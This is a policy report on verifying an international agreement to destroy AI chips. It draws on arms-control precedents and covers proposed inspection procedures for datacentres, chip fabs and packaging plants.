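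Inspections continued for another ten years. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy gives totals of 851 American inspections at 133 facilities in the former Soviet Union and 540 inspections at 31 American facilities. Inspections at both gates ended on 31 May 2001, when the inspection rights expired, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

The INF Treaty had a gap over missiles held by allies. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23s, a Soviet missile the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had left these missiles off its lists, saying they belonged to its allies. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that European governments destroyed their own short-range missiles between 1991 and 2002 without INF verification. Chips in third countries, such as the cluster in Johor, could cause a similar dispute.

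The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019), accusing Russia of breaking it with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Inspections had ended 18 years before the treaty did. Successfully destroying the existing weapons had not prevented a country from building new ones later.

### Tanks and chemical weapons

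Two other treaties divided destruction into stages with percentage targets. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons.

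| Treaty | Intermediate steps | Final deadline after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| INF | Limits on missiles and launchers at 29 months | 18 months or three years, by range |
| CFE | 25% of required reductions by 16 months, 60% by 28 months | 40 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1% of the most dangerous weapons by three years, 20% by five, 45% by seven | Ten years, extendable to 15 |

CFE members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the deadline in November 1995. Belarus halted work because of the cost and finished late. Russia, then at war in Chechnya, kept more equipment in its northern and southern regions than the treaty allowed. In 1996 the other members agreed to redraw those regions and gave Russia until 1999 to comply.

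A larger problem arose before the treaty was signed, when the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. This was legal because the treaty counted the weapons that were in Europe on the day it was signed. After Western governments objected, the Soviet Union promised in June 1991 to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved, including 6,000 tanks, by the end of 1995. The treaty's inspection system did not cover that promise, and Russia did not finish on time.

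Countries negotiating over chips would have the same opportunity, and chips are much easier to ship than tanks. A chip agreement could close this loophole by asking each side to account for all the chips it held, at home or abroad, on a date before the talks became public.

Destruction under the Chemical Weapons Convention ran much further behind schedule. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Russia was due to destroy the first 1% by 2000 but did not do so until 2003. The latest deadline allowed for finishing was 2012, but Russia took until 2017 and the United States until July 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the work, and nobody mistook the delays for large-scale secret stockpiling. Both countries had to build special plants to destroy the poison without harming workers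 or neighbours, which took money and years of argument over safety.

Destroying chips requires no such plants, and an industrial shredder could do it quickly. A government that missed a chip deadline would therefore have less of an excuse than Russia or the United States had. It might still cite the cost or contracts with private owners, and the other side would then have to decide whether to wait or to stop destroying its own chips.

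### Iraq and Syria

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to let the UN supervise their destruction. Iraq instead destroyed many of them in secret that summer and admitted it only in March 1992. UN inspectors then spent years digging up fragments and comparing them with Iraqi documents, many of which were incomplete.

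Inspectors in Iraq eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that the country had imported from the Soviet Union. Missiles were easier to account for than anthrax because they have serial numbers and leave large pieces of metal when destroyed. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had destroyed what it had left. Soil samples could show that somebody had dumped anthrax at a site but not how much, and inspectors suspected that Iraq could have made far more than it declared.

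This doubt contributed to the American and British case for invading Iraq in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Few governments had believed Iraq when it said this, because it had often lied to inspectors.

Whole chips, like the Scuds, have serial numbers and sales records. Shredded chips are harder to account for, as the anthrax was, because the fragments may show that chips were destroyed there but not how many worked or which models they were. A country that scrapped chips before the inspectors arrived, even in good faith, might never be able to prove that it had destroyed them. A chip agreement would therefore need to bar owners from discarding even broken chips until someone had recorded them.

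Syria's case was different because inspectors did confirm the destruction of what it declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped ship them abroad, mostly for destruction at sea or in commercial plants, and the last declared weapons had been destroyed by January 2016. But OPCW inspectors found traces of nerve agents that did not match the declaration, and Syria kept amending it. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been linked to the programme.

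Inspectors had a good figure for the weapons destroyed (X in the formula for residual stock) but not for the undeclared stock (U). More cameras at the destruction sites would not have helped them estimate U. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection, but none has ever done so. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) suggests that states are reluctant to accuse a suspect that has a powerful ally. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. This would not find chips in storage, but it might help once a cheater started using them.

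### Daley's three warnings

Inspection systems also depend on how much doubt governments will tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to help enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept and did not come from seismology. The two governments had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

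Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from this and later history. First, the access that reassures one side may reveal the other's secrets. Missile silos are separate from ordinary industry, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector looking for weapons could learn a company's trade secrets. AI datacentres have a similar problem because the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. Daley wants monitoring systems to reveal as little as possible beyond the evidence needed to check compliance, and to let the inspected side confirm what inspectors collected and kept.

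He also warns that software that helps inspectors detect forbidden AI training could reveal, from the same data, how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are. Inspected countries would have to worry about what future AI might infer from records they hand over today.

The third is that no instrument can establish how much verification is enough. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody was sure how well it would work or whether a cheater could hide the digging. Opponents assumed the worst and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

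Daley fears that these problems make each other worse. A government that worries about spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying.

He developed the warnings for an agreement in which the United States and China would report large AI training runs. Destroying chips would avoid some of these problems because inspectors would not need to examine the chips' work. But inspectors would still learn where each side keeps its chips and how many its military uses, and that information would remain valuable if half the chips survived. His third warning applies in full, because if a treaty cut declared stocks by 90%, negotiators would have to decide whether 1% undeclared was tolerable, and opponents could always ask for a smaller number.

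Daley also assumes that both governments would benefit from warning of each other's progress, and concedes that a country expecting a decisive lead might not want to provide that warning. Destroying chips is a much bigger sacrifice than reporting training runs. A country that expected such a lead would not agree to destroy its chips, even if inspections were perfect.

### How far chips resemble weapons

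NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that treating AI as a countable class of weapons is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over inputs such as computing power, factories, talent and energy. This is a persuasive objection to counting AI, but a destruction agreement would count only chips, which are one of those inputs.

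AI chips are also much smaller than missiles, which is a more practical difference. Inspectors at Magna could ignore any cargo shorter than about 3.7 metres. An AI chip fits in a bag, so gate inspectors at a datacentre would need to check people and small parcels as well as lorries. Votkinsk was manageable because inspectors could focus on a few large openings, which would not be enough at a datacentre.

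Destroying AI chips would also involve much larger numbers. Over three years, American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy an average of 12 missiles a week. Destroying half of the roughly 15 million H100e that American companies owned at the end of 2025 over the same period would require destroying about 48,000 H100e a week. Inspectors could not examine each chip as closely as they did each missile, so they would have to scan serial numbers automatically and test samples. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that inspectors earning $80,000 to $130,000 a year would leave for AI companies that pay several times as much. Hiring would be easier if the work did not need AI experts, and it might not, since counting and shredding chips is closer to what the technicians at Votkinsk did.

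The INF Treaty completely banned the missiles it covered, so a single SS-20 found anywhere after the deadline would have proved a violation. Most chip proposals would leave each side with some chips, so inspectors who found an H100 in a warehouse would have to check whether it was on the declared list before they could call it a violation. The CFE Treaty is the better comparison because it also left its members with legal weapons that had to match a declaration. A total ban on advanced chips, such as Krueger's, would make violations easier to recognise but would be much harder to negotiate.

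Missiles have few civilian uses and armies owned all of them, whereas private companies own most AI chips and earn money from them. Those companies would have reason to resist or evade an agreement even if their government meant to keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because OPCW inspectors routinely visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect business secrets. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that those rules have changed little since 1997, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Each new generation of chips would have to be added to the treaty's table of values.

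Chips are easier to control than weapons for two reasons. A hidden chip is of little use until its owner powers it and connects it to other chips, whereas a hidden missile can threaten another country while in storage. Hidden chips also lose value as newer ones appear, although a halt in chip production would slow this.

Past treaties most strongly support procedures that work regardless of an object's size: an agreed starting date, a duty to report every move, and a ban on destroying anything before inspectors have identified it. The inspected side should also have to explain any discrepancy, as it did at the Votkinsk plant, where it had to show what was inside a suspicious container. None of these procedures can find undeclared stocks, and this is where the treaties' record is weakest. Syria declared its weapons under the scrutiny of most of the world's governments, yet inspectors were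 still looking for missing ones more than ten years later.

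## How inspectors would watch a datacentre

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips should be. They have to confirm the count, then make sure that no chip leaves or moves without being recorded until it is destroyed. Nobody has tried this at scale, so the evidence consists of written designs. These borrow heavily from nuclear inspections, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) tools with the needs of AI governance. The designs also depend on the inspected country's consent, which is why *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists datacentre inspections separately from satellites and other methods that a country can use alone.

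### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most complete of these designs. It is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year.

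Scher and colleagues would keep most chips running under supervision. They considered destroying the chips, which would lengthen the time a rule-breaker needed to catch up, but they think inspectors can track chips well enough to make destruction unnecessary. A destruction agreement could still use their rules for declared sites, both for chips awaiting destruction and for those that are kept.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. It would have to give both governments everything it learned, so that each could reach its own conclusions. Other countries could join. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, and could respond to violations with sanctions or ultimately by disrupting the offender's AI projects.

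The weakest provision concerns challenge inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, each could block inspections of its own territory.

The main rule for declared sites is that any group of chips with more than 16 H100e must be in a facility inspectors can visit. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, share a fast network link or work together on one task. Three ordinary H100 servers, with eight chips each, would exceed the threshold if they were in the same building. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Few private individuals own that many, and smaller groups would be harder to find.

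The threshold suits a limit on training better than a limit on total stock. If 10,000 offices each kept 15 H100e, they would hold 150,000 H100e that nobody had to register. That is about 7.5% of China's stock at the end of 2025, or three-quarters of what China would have left after a 90% cut. The draft forbids owners to split up larger groups to get under the threshold, and its drafters don't expect many chips to be held outside such groups. An agreement on deep cuts would still need a lower threshold or an allowance for small holdings in each side's total.

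The draft's appendix proposes finding existing chips in order of cluster size:

| Deadline | Clusters to register | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100e | Monitors go to the sites, which mostly keep operating |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 H100e | Authorities trace sales and interview people who build and maintain datacentres |
| Day 100 | Over 100 H100e | Owners move clusters of under 1,000 H100e into larger monitored sites |
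| Year 2 | Over 16 H100e | Authorities look for the remaining small clusters |

Each country's own authorities would do most of the searching for chips. They could require owners to report their chips, demand several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, and offer payment or cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records and accompany large shipments. Because most chips are in a few big facilities, the owners' reports and sales records should cover most of the stock. Owners would keep legal title to relocated chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

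The appendix doesn't quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register and gather every cluster above the threshold. The mismatch would matter if one side had to start destroying chips on day 121 while the other was still finding its small clusters. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses.

### The site plan and the first count

Three other designs add detail about what inspectors would do at each site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret datacentres, since stolen or hidden chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes difficult conditions, such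 as military use of the chips for secret work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including monitoring devices attached to the chips and interviews with staff. All three deal mostly with checking what chips compute, which an agreement to destroy chips could largely skip.

A procedure assembled from these designs would begin with the operator giving inspectors drawings of each building, showing its entrances, loading docks, power supply, computer halls, storerooms and repair areas. Inspectors would walk through the site and compare it with the drawings, which nuclear inspectors have long done, according to Harack and colleagues. They could then seal the doors not needed for daily work. Under the MIRI draft, operators would also be asked to avoid keeping other kinds of computers in the same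 facility as AI chips. Separating them would shorten the inspection, but many datacentres today house both.

The operator would next hand over the register. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it must list the chips' type, number and location, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. Nvidia's large Blackwell systems put 72 chips in one rack, a cabinet of linked servers, so a site with 100,000 of these chips has about 1,400 racks. Inspectors can count racks quickly, but checking serial numbers takes longer because the chips sit inside servers under cooling equipment.

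Software can report a chip's serial number without anyone opening the server, but the operator controls that software and could make it report the numbers listed in the register. Inspectors would therefore need to have some randomly chosen servers opened so they could read the numbers on the hardware. They would also have to rule out dummies and dead chips, perhaps by watching the operator run a test program that both sides had examined. Each H100 contains a secret cryptographic key that could prove its identity, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could stop a determined government from extracting the key.

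Once inspectors have checked a server, they can seal it. One cheap seal that Harack and colleagues mention uses glue with glitter in it. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, and an inspector photographs the pattern and checks the seal against the photograph at the next visit. But a site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 12,500 seals, while the IAEA has about 23,000 in place at all the world's nuclear facilities. Sealing whole racks would take far fewer, but each repair would then break the seal on dozens of chips that the technician had no reason to touch.

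### Cameras and gates

Cameras would monitor the racks between visits. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras instead of relying on the operator's, and to aim them at the chips to record anyone removing, adding or altering hardware. Harack and colleagues suggest adding infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors, which could reveal tampering without revealing the computation. Remote monitoring has a long record with nuclear material, though not with chips, and the IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 other sensors. If a camera failed, inspectors would have to recheck the racks it covered.

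At the gates, the procedure would resemble the one at Votkinsk, but with much smaller objects to look for. A working version might have these rules:

1. All hardware enters and leaves through one loading dock, and the operator declares each shipment in advance.
2. Inspectors compare the serial numbers in a shipment with the declaration, and look inside or X-ray every other vehicle and large container.
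3. Staff and visitors use a separate entrance, leave bags and personal electronics in lockers outside, and walk through a scanner.
4. Tools and maintenance equipment stay inside the perimeter.
5. If firefighters or ambulance crews have to enter without checks, inspectors recheck the affected halls afterwards.

Inspectors would check arrivals as carefully as departures, since a side that wanted to steal real chips would first have to bring in dummies to replace them. Scher and Thiergart think a datacentre's existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides monitored them. They estimate gate monitoring could be ready in under two years, compared with under one year for a registry and physical counts.

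The gates wouldn't need to catch every stolen chip, because a thief would either leave an empty slot in a server or have to fit a dummy in front of a camera and repair the seal. Even then, a random check might find the dummy months later. This protection is strong against a dishonest employee but weaker against a government, which controls the guards, the electricity and the building, and could stage a power cut that disabled every camera at once. The inspectors' equipment would therefore need its own batteries and storage, and a long outage should trigger a recount of all the chips on the site.

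### Failed chips and spares

Chips also leave datacentres for legitimate reasons, mostly because they break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during 54 days of training at Meta on up to 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. That is about nine faults per 100 chips a year. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 9,000 faults a year, or 25 a day.

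Some of those chips would work again after a restart, so the number that technicians replace is probably lower. Fault rates may differ at other sites and for newer chips. But even if only a third of the faults led to a replacement, about eight chips a day would come out of the racks at one site. Technicians may also replace a whole board to fix one chip, which would remove several working chips too.

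The rules in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be hard to follow with this many replacements. They require 14 days' notice and approval before anyone transfers a chip, and an updated register at least every 90 days. At 25 replacements a day, about 2,200 entries would be out of date by the next update. A site could cope by keeping a locked store of spares that inspectors had already counted. When a chip failed, a technician would take a spare, record both serial numbers and put the failed chip in a locked cage, and an inspector would reseal the server. The failed chips could then leave once a month in a batch of about 750, under a single notice.

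A side could try to exploit this flow by reporting working chips as broken. Misreporting 1,000 chips a year would raise the site's apparent failure rate from 9% to 10%, which no inspector could distinguish from bad luck. The draft removes most of the incentive by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. It also forbids owners to salvage or sell the parts without permission. Chipmakers would dislike these rules because they can repair some of the chips customers return. The parties could allow repairs at declared workshops with the same gate controls, but inspectors would then have more sites to watch.

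A side could also keep more working chips by offering dead ones for destruction. At Meta's fault rate, a site of 100,000 chips could offer up to 27,000 dead chips over three years and keep the same number of working ones. To prevent this, the agreement would have to give no credit for chips that fail before they are due for destruction, or set its targets by the number of working chips that remain.

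### How many racks to check

Inspectors cannot open every server on every visit, so they would check racks at random, using the same arithmetic as for serial numbers. If 1% of racks are not as declared, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If only 0.1% are not as declared, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

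Those figures assume a large number of racks, so they work best for a whole country. The 15 million H100e that American companies owned at the end of 2025 would fill about 83,000 racks if they were all 72-chip Blackwell systems, at 180 H100e per rack, though many were older chips in smaller servers. With 83,000 racks, inspectors would probably detect a discrepancy of 830 racks (150,000 H100e) by making 300 checks, or a discrepancy of 83 racks (15,000 H100e) by making 3,000.

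At a single site, small discrepancies are much harder to find by sampling. If 1% of a site's 1,400 racks are wrong, or 14 racks, inspectors would need to check about 270 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one rack is wrong, they would need to check about 1,330 for the same chance. Inspectors should therefore draw samples from the national register and accept that they may miss a single bad rack at a given site.

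The calculation also depends on the inspected side not knowing which racks inspectors will choose. That side must submit the register first, and inspectors should name the racks only once they are at the site with cameras running. The draft treaty allows a team up to 12 hours to travel from an international airport to a site, which would be ample time to replace a dummy with a real chip. Inspectors also have to check every chip in a chosen rack, or at least pick chips at random, because if they always opened the top server, a cheater could put the dummies at the bottom.

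Inspectors can spread the checks over time with little loss of accuracy, because a chip that is missing one month will still be missing the next. If 1% of racks were wrong and inspectors checked 100 at random each month, they would have a 63% chance of finding a bad one in the first month and a 95% chance within three. A side that wanted to hide chips for years would have to get through dozens of these monthly checks without being caught.

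Inspectors may find mismatches even when nobody is cheating. If clerical errors affect 0.5% of racks, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one. A treaty that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon collapse. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned. Operators would have good reason to keep accurate records, since each error would bring inspectors back.

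### Managed access, spying and targeting

Governments and companies may object that inspectors would steal secrets during their visits. The usual answer is managed access, or inspection under agreed limits. Nuclear inspectors have accepted limits on where they can go, let hosts cover sensitive equipment, and measured objects from the outside instead of looking inside. At a military datacentre, the host might cover screens and labels, lead inspectors along a fixed route and open only the racks that the inspectors chose. Baker and colleagues add that the host's staff could accompany inspectors at all times, as in nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, though they concede that other members might find this unfair.

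Harack and colleagues think there is little danger that visits would expose secrets. An inspector using only human senses would see what they came to check, which is the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, but not the models, data or code. Harack (2026) later argues more broadly, in *AI Verification*, that new tools could verify AI rules without making governments or companies expose their secrets.

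The inventory can be secret, however, especially at military sites, and rivals can use the wiring between racks to estimate the largest training run a company could attempt. Managed access cannot hide the number of chips, because that is what inspectors are there to verify. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, which would at least stop inspectors from learning about that equipment.

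The inspectors' equipment poses a greater spying risk than what the inspectors see. A camera or sensor could contain a hidden transmitter, and very detailed power readings can sometimes leak data from a computer. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and keep them all off the internet. They admit these precautions would be challenging. A destruction agreement could avoid some of the difficulty by doing without detailed power sensors and network taps, since it would rely mostly on cameras, seals and counts.

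The other objection is that a list of datacentres is also a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that countries can deter attacks or shield their sites. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because both countries also had missile submarines that the other could not easily find, so the lists didn't expose all their weapons. Datacentres can't be moved out of sight, and they depend on electrical and cooling equipment that is hard to protect. Declaring the largest sites would reveal little, though, because satellites can already spot them. The main loss of secrecy would come from declaring smaller and military sites.

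The draft treaty strengthens this objection. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places partly so that they would be easier to disable if a country broke the agreement. A government that distrusted the other side would have good reason to resist consolidation, especially after a deep cut, when a few sites might hold all the chips it had left.

Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise for militaries, in which inspectors check a datacentre built into shipping containers and the owner then moves it to a secret location. Monitoring hardware inside would keep confirming that nobody had altered the contents. They list this as a subject for research. It would work better for chips that a country was allowed to keep than for chips it had promised to destroy, because inspectors would eventually have to see the chips due for destruction again.

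### How many inspectors

Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors could not frequently examine millions of chips in detail. But they think a reasonable number of inspectors could handle the initial check of a site, rechecks after repairs or challenges, and random inspections.

Each site would need roughly 25 inspectors, close to the limit of 30 at Votkinsk. This assumes five posts staffed around the clock, with two at the loading dock, two at the staff entrance and one for repairs and cameras. Each post takes about five people, allowing for leave. The first count would need extra help for a short time. If a pair of inspectors spent 20 minutes on each of 1,400 racks, five pairs would finish in about 12 working days. Nobody has measured how long a rack takes, and opening all its servers would take much longer.

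The number of inspectors each country would have to host depends mainly on how concentrated its chips are. If sites held 100,000 H100e each, the American stock at the end of 2025 would occupy 150 sites and need 3,750 Chinese inspectors. China's roughly 2 million H100e would occupy 20 sites and need 500 American inspectors. If sites held only 10,000 H100e each, the United States would have to host 37,500 inspectors, which is hardly plausible. Smaller sites would therefore have to rely on cameras, seals and occasional visits, or close and send their chips elsewhere.

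A datacentre would need more than two foreign inspectors, because they would have to watch the gates day and night in case the host government was helping the operator cheat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has only two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, but they work for the government that licenses the plant and can call on its courts and police.

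## Monitoring fabs and the supply of new chips

The agreement might fail within a year even if inspectors guarded every declared datacentre, because fabs would keep making new chips. Industry data show where those chips could be counted, and a few designs describe how to count them, but nobody has tried these designs in a working fab.

### How quickly new chips would replace destroyed ones

Suppose a country's stock of computing power, S, has been doubling every T months. On that trend, new chips add S × (2^(t/T) − 1) over the next t months. If the country destroys a share *f* of its stock at once and production continues as before, the stock is back to its old size when the additions equal the loss:

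2^(t/T) − 1 = f, so t = T × log₂(1 + f)

The country would take 0.58T months to recover from a 50% cut and 0.93T months to recover from a 90% cut. Even if it destroyed every chip, it would return to its original computing power after T months.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a doubling time of nine months, as of October 2026, for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If sales keep growing steadily, the world's whole stock eventually doubles at the same pace. The stock grew faster than that in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates it tripled, which means it doubled about every 7.6 months. The table gives the recovery time in months for both rates, and for a case where output stops growing but the fabs keep running.

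| Share destroyed | Stock doubling every 9 months | Stock doubling every 7.6 months | Output frozen (9-month case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |

Freezing chip output would help little. A stock that doubles every nine months is gaining about 7.7% of its present size each month, so output frozen at its current level would equal the whole stock in only 13 months. If today's growth continues, new chips would reverse a 50% cut in the stock in about five months, compared with two years in the earlier example of constant output. The INF Treaty allowed three years for destroying missiles, and a stock that doubles every nine months grows sixteen-fold in that time.

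The formula leaves out chips that wear out, and uses a global growth rate. China would probably recover more slowly than the United States. Huawei made an estimated 530,000 H100e in 2025, so at that rate it would need almost two years to replace half of China's roughly 2 million. An agreement that required destroying chips but didn't cover production would therefore favour the United States, unless China could import replacements. But the United States couldn't ignore Chinese fabs. If China cut its stock by 90%, it would have about 200,000 H100e left, and Huawei could add more than twice that in a year.

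### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip's processor starts as a pattern that a lithography machine projects onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need a 165-ton extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The fab builds up the circuits layer by layer, and technicians then test the wafer and cut it into dies.

Memory companies separately make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The packaging plant sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough for a modern AI chip. Assemblers then build the packaged chips into devices, the devices into servers and the servers into racks. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are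 Made* describes this sequence.

The table lists who controls each step outside China. The third column gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much of the supply went into chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. The HBM shares are based on revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and come from *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

| Step | Main companies | Used by the four AI chip designers | What inspectors could count |
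|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | not estimated | Machines |
| Advanced processor dies | TSMC (about 90%) | about 10% | Wafers, working dies |
| HBM | SK Hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | about 90% | Memory stacks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 87% of CoWoS | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Many contractors | not estimated | Servers, serial numbers |

Lithography machines are the easiest items to find because they are too large for a person to carry out. But the number of machines sets only an upper limit on production, and most of what they make is not for AI. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's newest wafers than the four AI chip designers combined. Because AI takes only about a tenth of advanced wafers, a fab that switched 1% of its wafers from phones to AI would raise its AI output by about 10%.

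The best place to count new AI chips is the packaging plant, where dies and memory are combined into a recognisable AI chip. Most advanced packaging is for AI, and once packaged, the chips go to many different assemblers and customers.

This advantage may not last. TSMC could package about 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to the industry figures Epoch AI uses. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of rapid expansion. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that other packaging companies are expanding too and that Intel offers a competing process called EMIB. If governments waited a few years before agreeing, inspectors would need to cover more plants.

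### Why counting wafers is not enough

Some dies on every wafer don't work. The share that do is called the yield, and the number of chips a fab's wafers can supply is

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI dies, or 600,000 dies in total. If the fab tells inspectors that 65% of them work when the true figure is 70%, it hides 30,000 working dies a month. With one die per chip, as in the H100, that would be 30,000 H100e a month, or 360,000 a year. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use two dies each, so the same lie would hide 15,000 chips a month, worth about 37,500 H100e.

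A five-point error is small compared with how much yields vary. Epoch AI estimates yields of 50–85% for advanced dies, with larger dies at the lower end. Inspectors who knew only that range could count all 10,000 wafers correctly and still not know whether the fab had made 300,000 working dies or 510,000. Yields also improve as engineers learn a new process, so a fab could hide extra dies by reporting a yield that was accurate a year earlier.

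Die yield depends on the standard the dies have to meet. A die that fails the test for a top chip model may be good enough for a weaker one, and a side that wanted undeclared chips could use dies that no paying customer would accept. The agreement should therefore count every die as working until it is destroyed.

### Checking dies, memory and scrap

Inspectors can avoid relying on reported yields by counting failed dies as well as working ones. Every candidate die has to end up in a finished chip, in stock or in the scrap. In the example, a fab that falsely reported a 65% yield would have to present 210,000 failed dies a month, but only 180,000 would have failed. If the fab kept the 30,000 unreported working dies, the scrap would be short by that number. If it put them in the scrap to make up the count, inspectors who retested 20 scrapped dies at random would have about a 95% chance of finding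 at least one that worked.

This method works only if the fab keeps its scrap until inspectors have counted it, and if the inspectors can trust the test. The chip's designer writes the test program, so a dishonest designer could write one that fails good dies. To check the program, inspectors could first run it on dies they had taken from finished chips.

Yield errors matter much less at the packaging plant. The established form of CoWoS typically yields 95–99%, and the headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, puts TSMC near the top of that range. If 420,000 good dies a month went into single-die packages, an error of one percentage point would hide 4,200 chips, a seventh of the number hidden by the five-point error at the fab.

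At a 98% yield, the same plant would also produce 8,400 failed packages a month. The plant discards the dies and memory in these packages, but some of those parts may still work and could be salvaged. Inspectors would need to count the failed packages, keep them in a locked store and watch the plant crush them.

Memory provides a separate check. The HBM makers would declare how many stacks they had shipped to each packaging plant, and the plant would declare how many it had received, used and scrapped. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and TSMC is Taiwanese, so companies in both places would have to report the same false total. The amount of memory per chip varies, however. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model, has 288 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so the memory missing from one B300 could supply three H100s. The check would also miss weaker AI chips built with ordinary memory.

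A working arrangement might have these rules:

1. Fabs declare each batch of AI wafers before they start it, and inspectors compare a random sample of all finished wafers with the declared designs.
2. Dies travel to the packaging plant in sealed containers, with a count at both ends.
3. Memory makers and packaging plants send inspectors matching shipment records.
4. The packaging plant gives each finished chip a serial number and enters it in the national register before it leaves.
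5. Inspectors witness the destruction of failed dies, memory stacks and packages.

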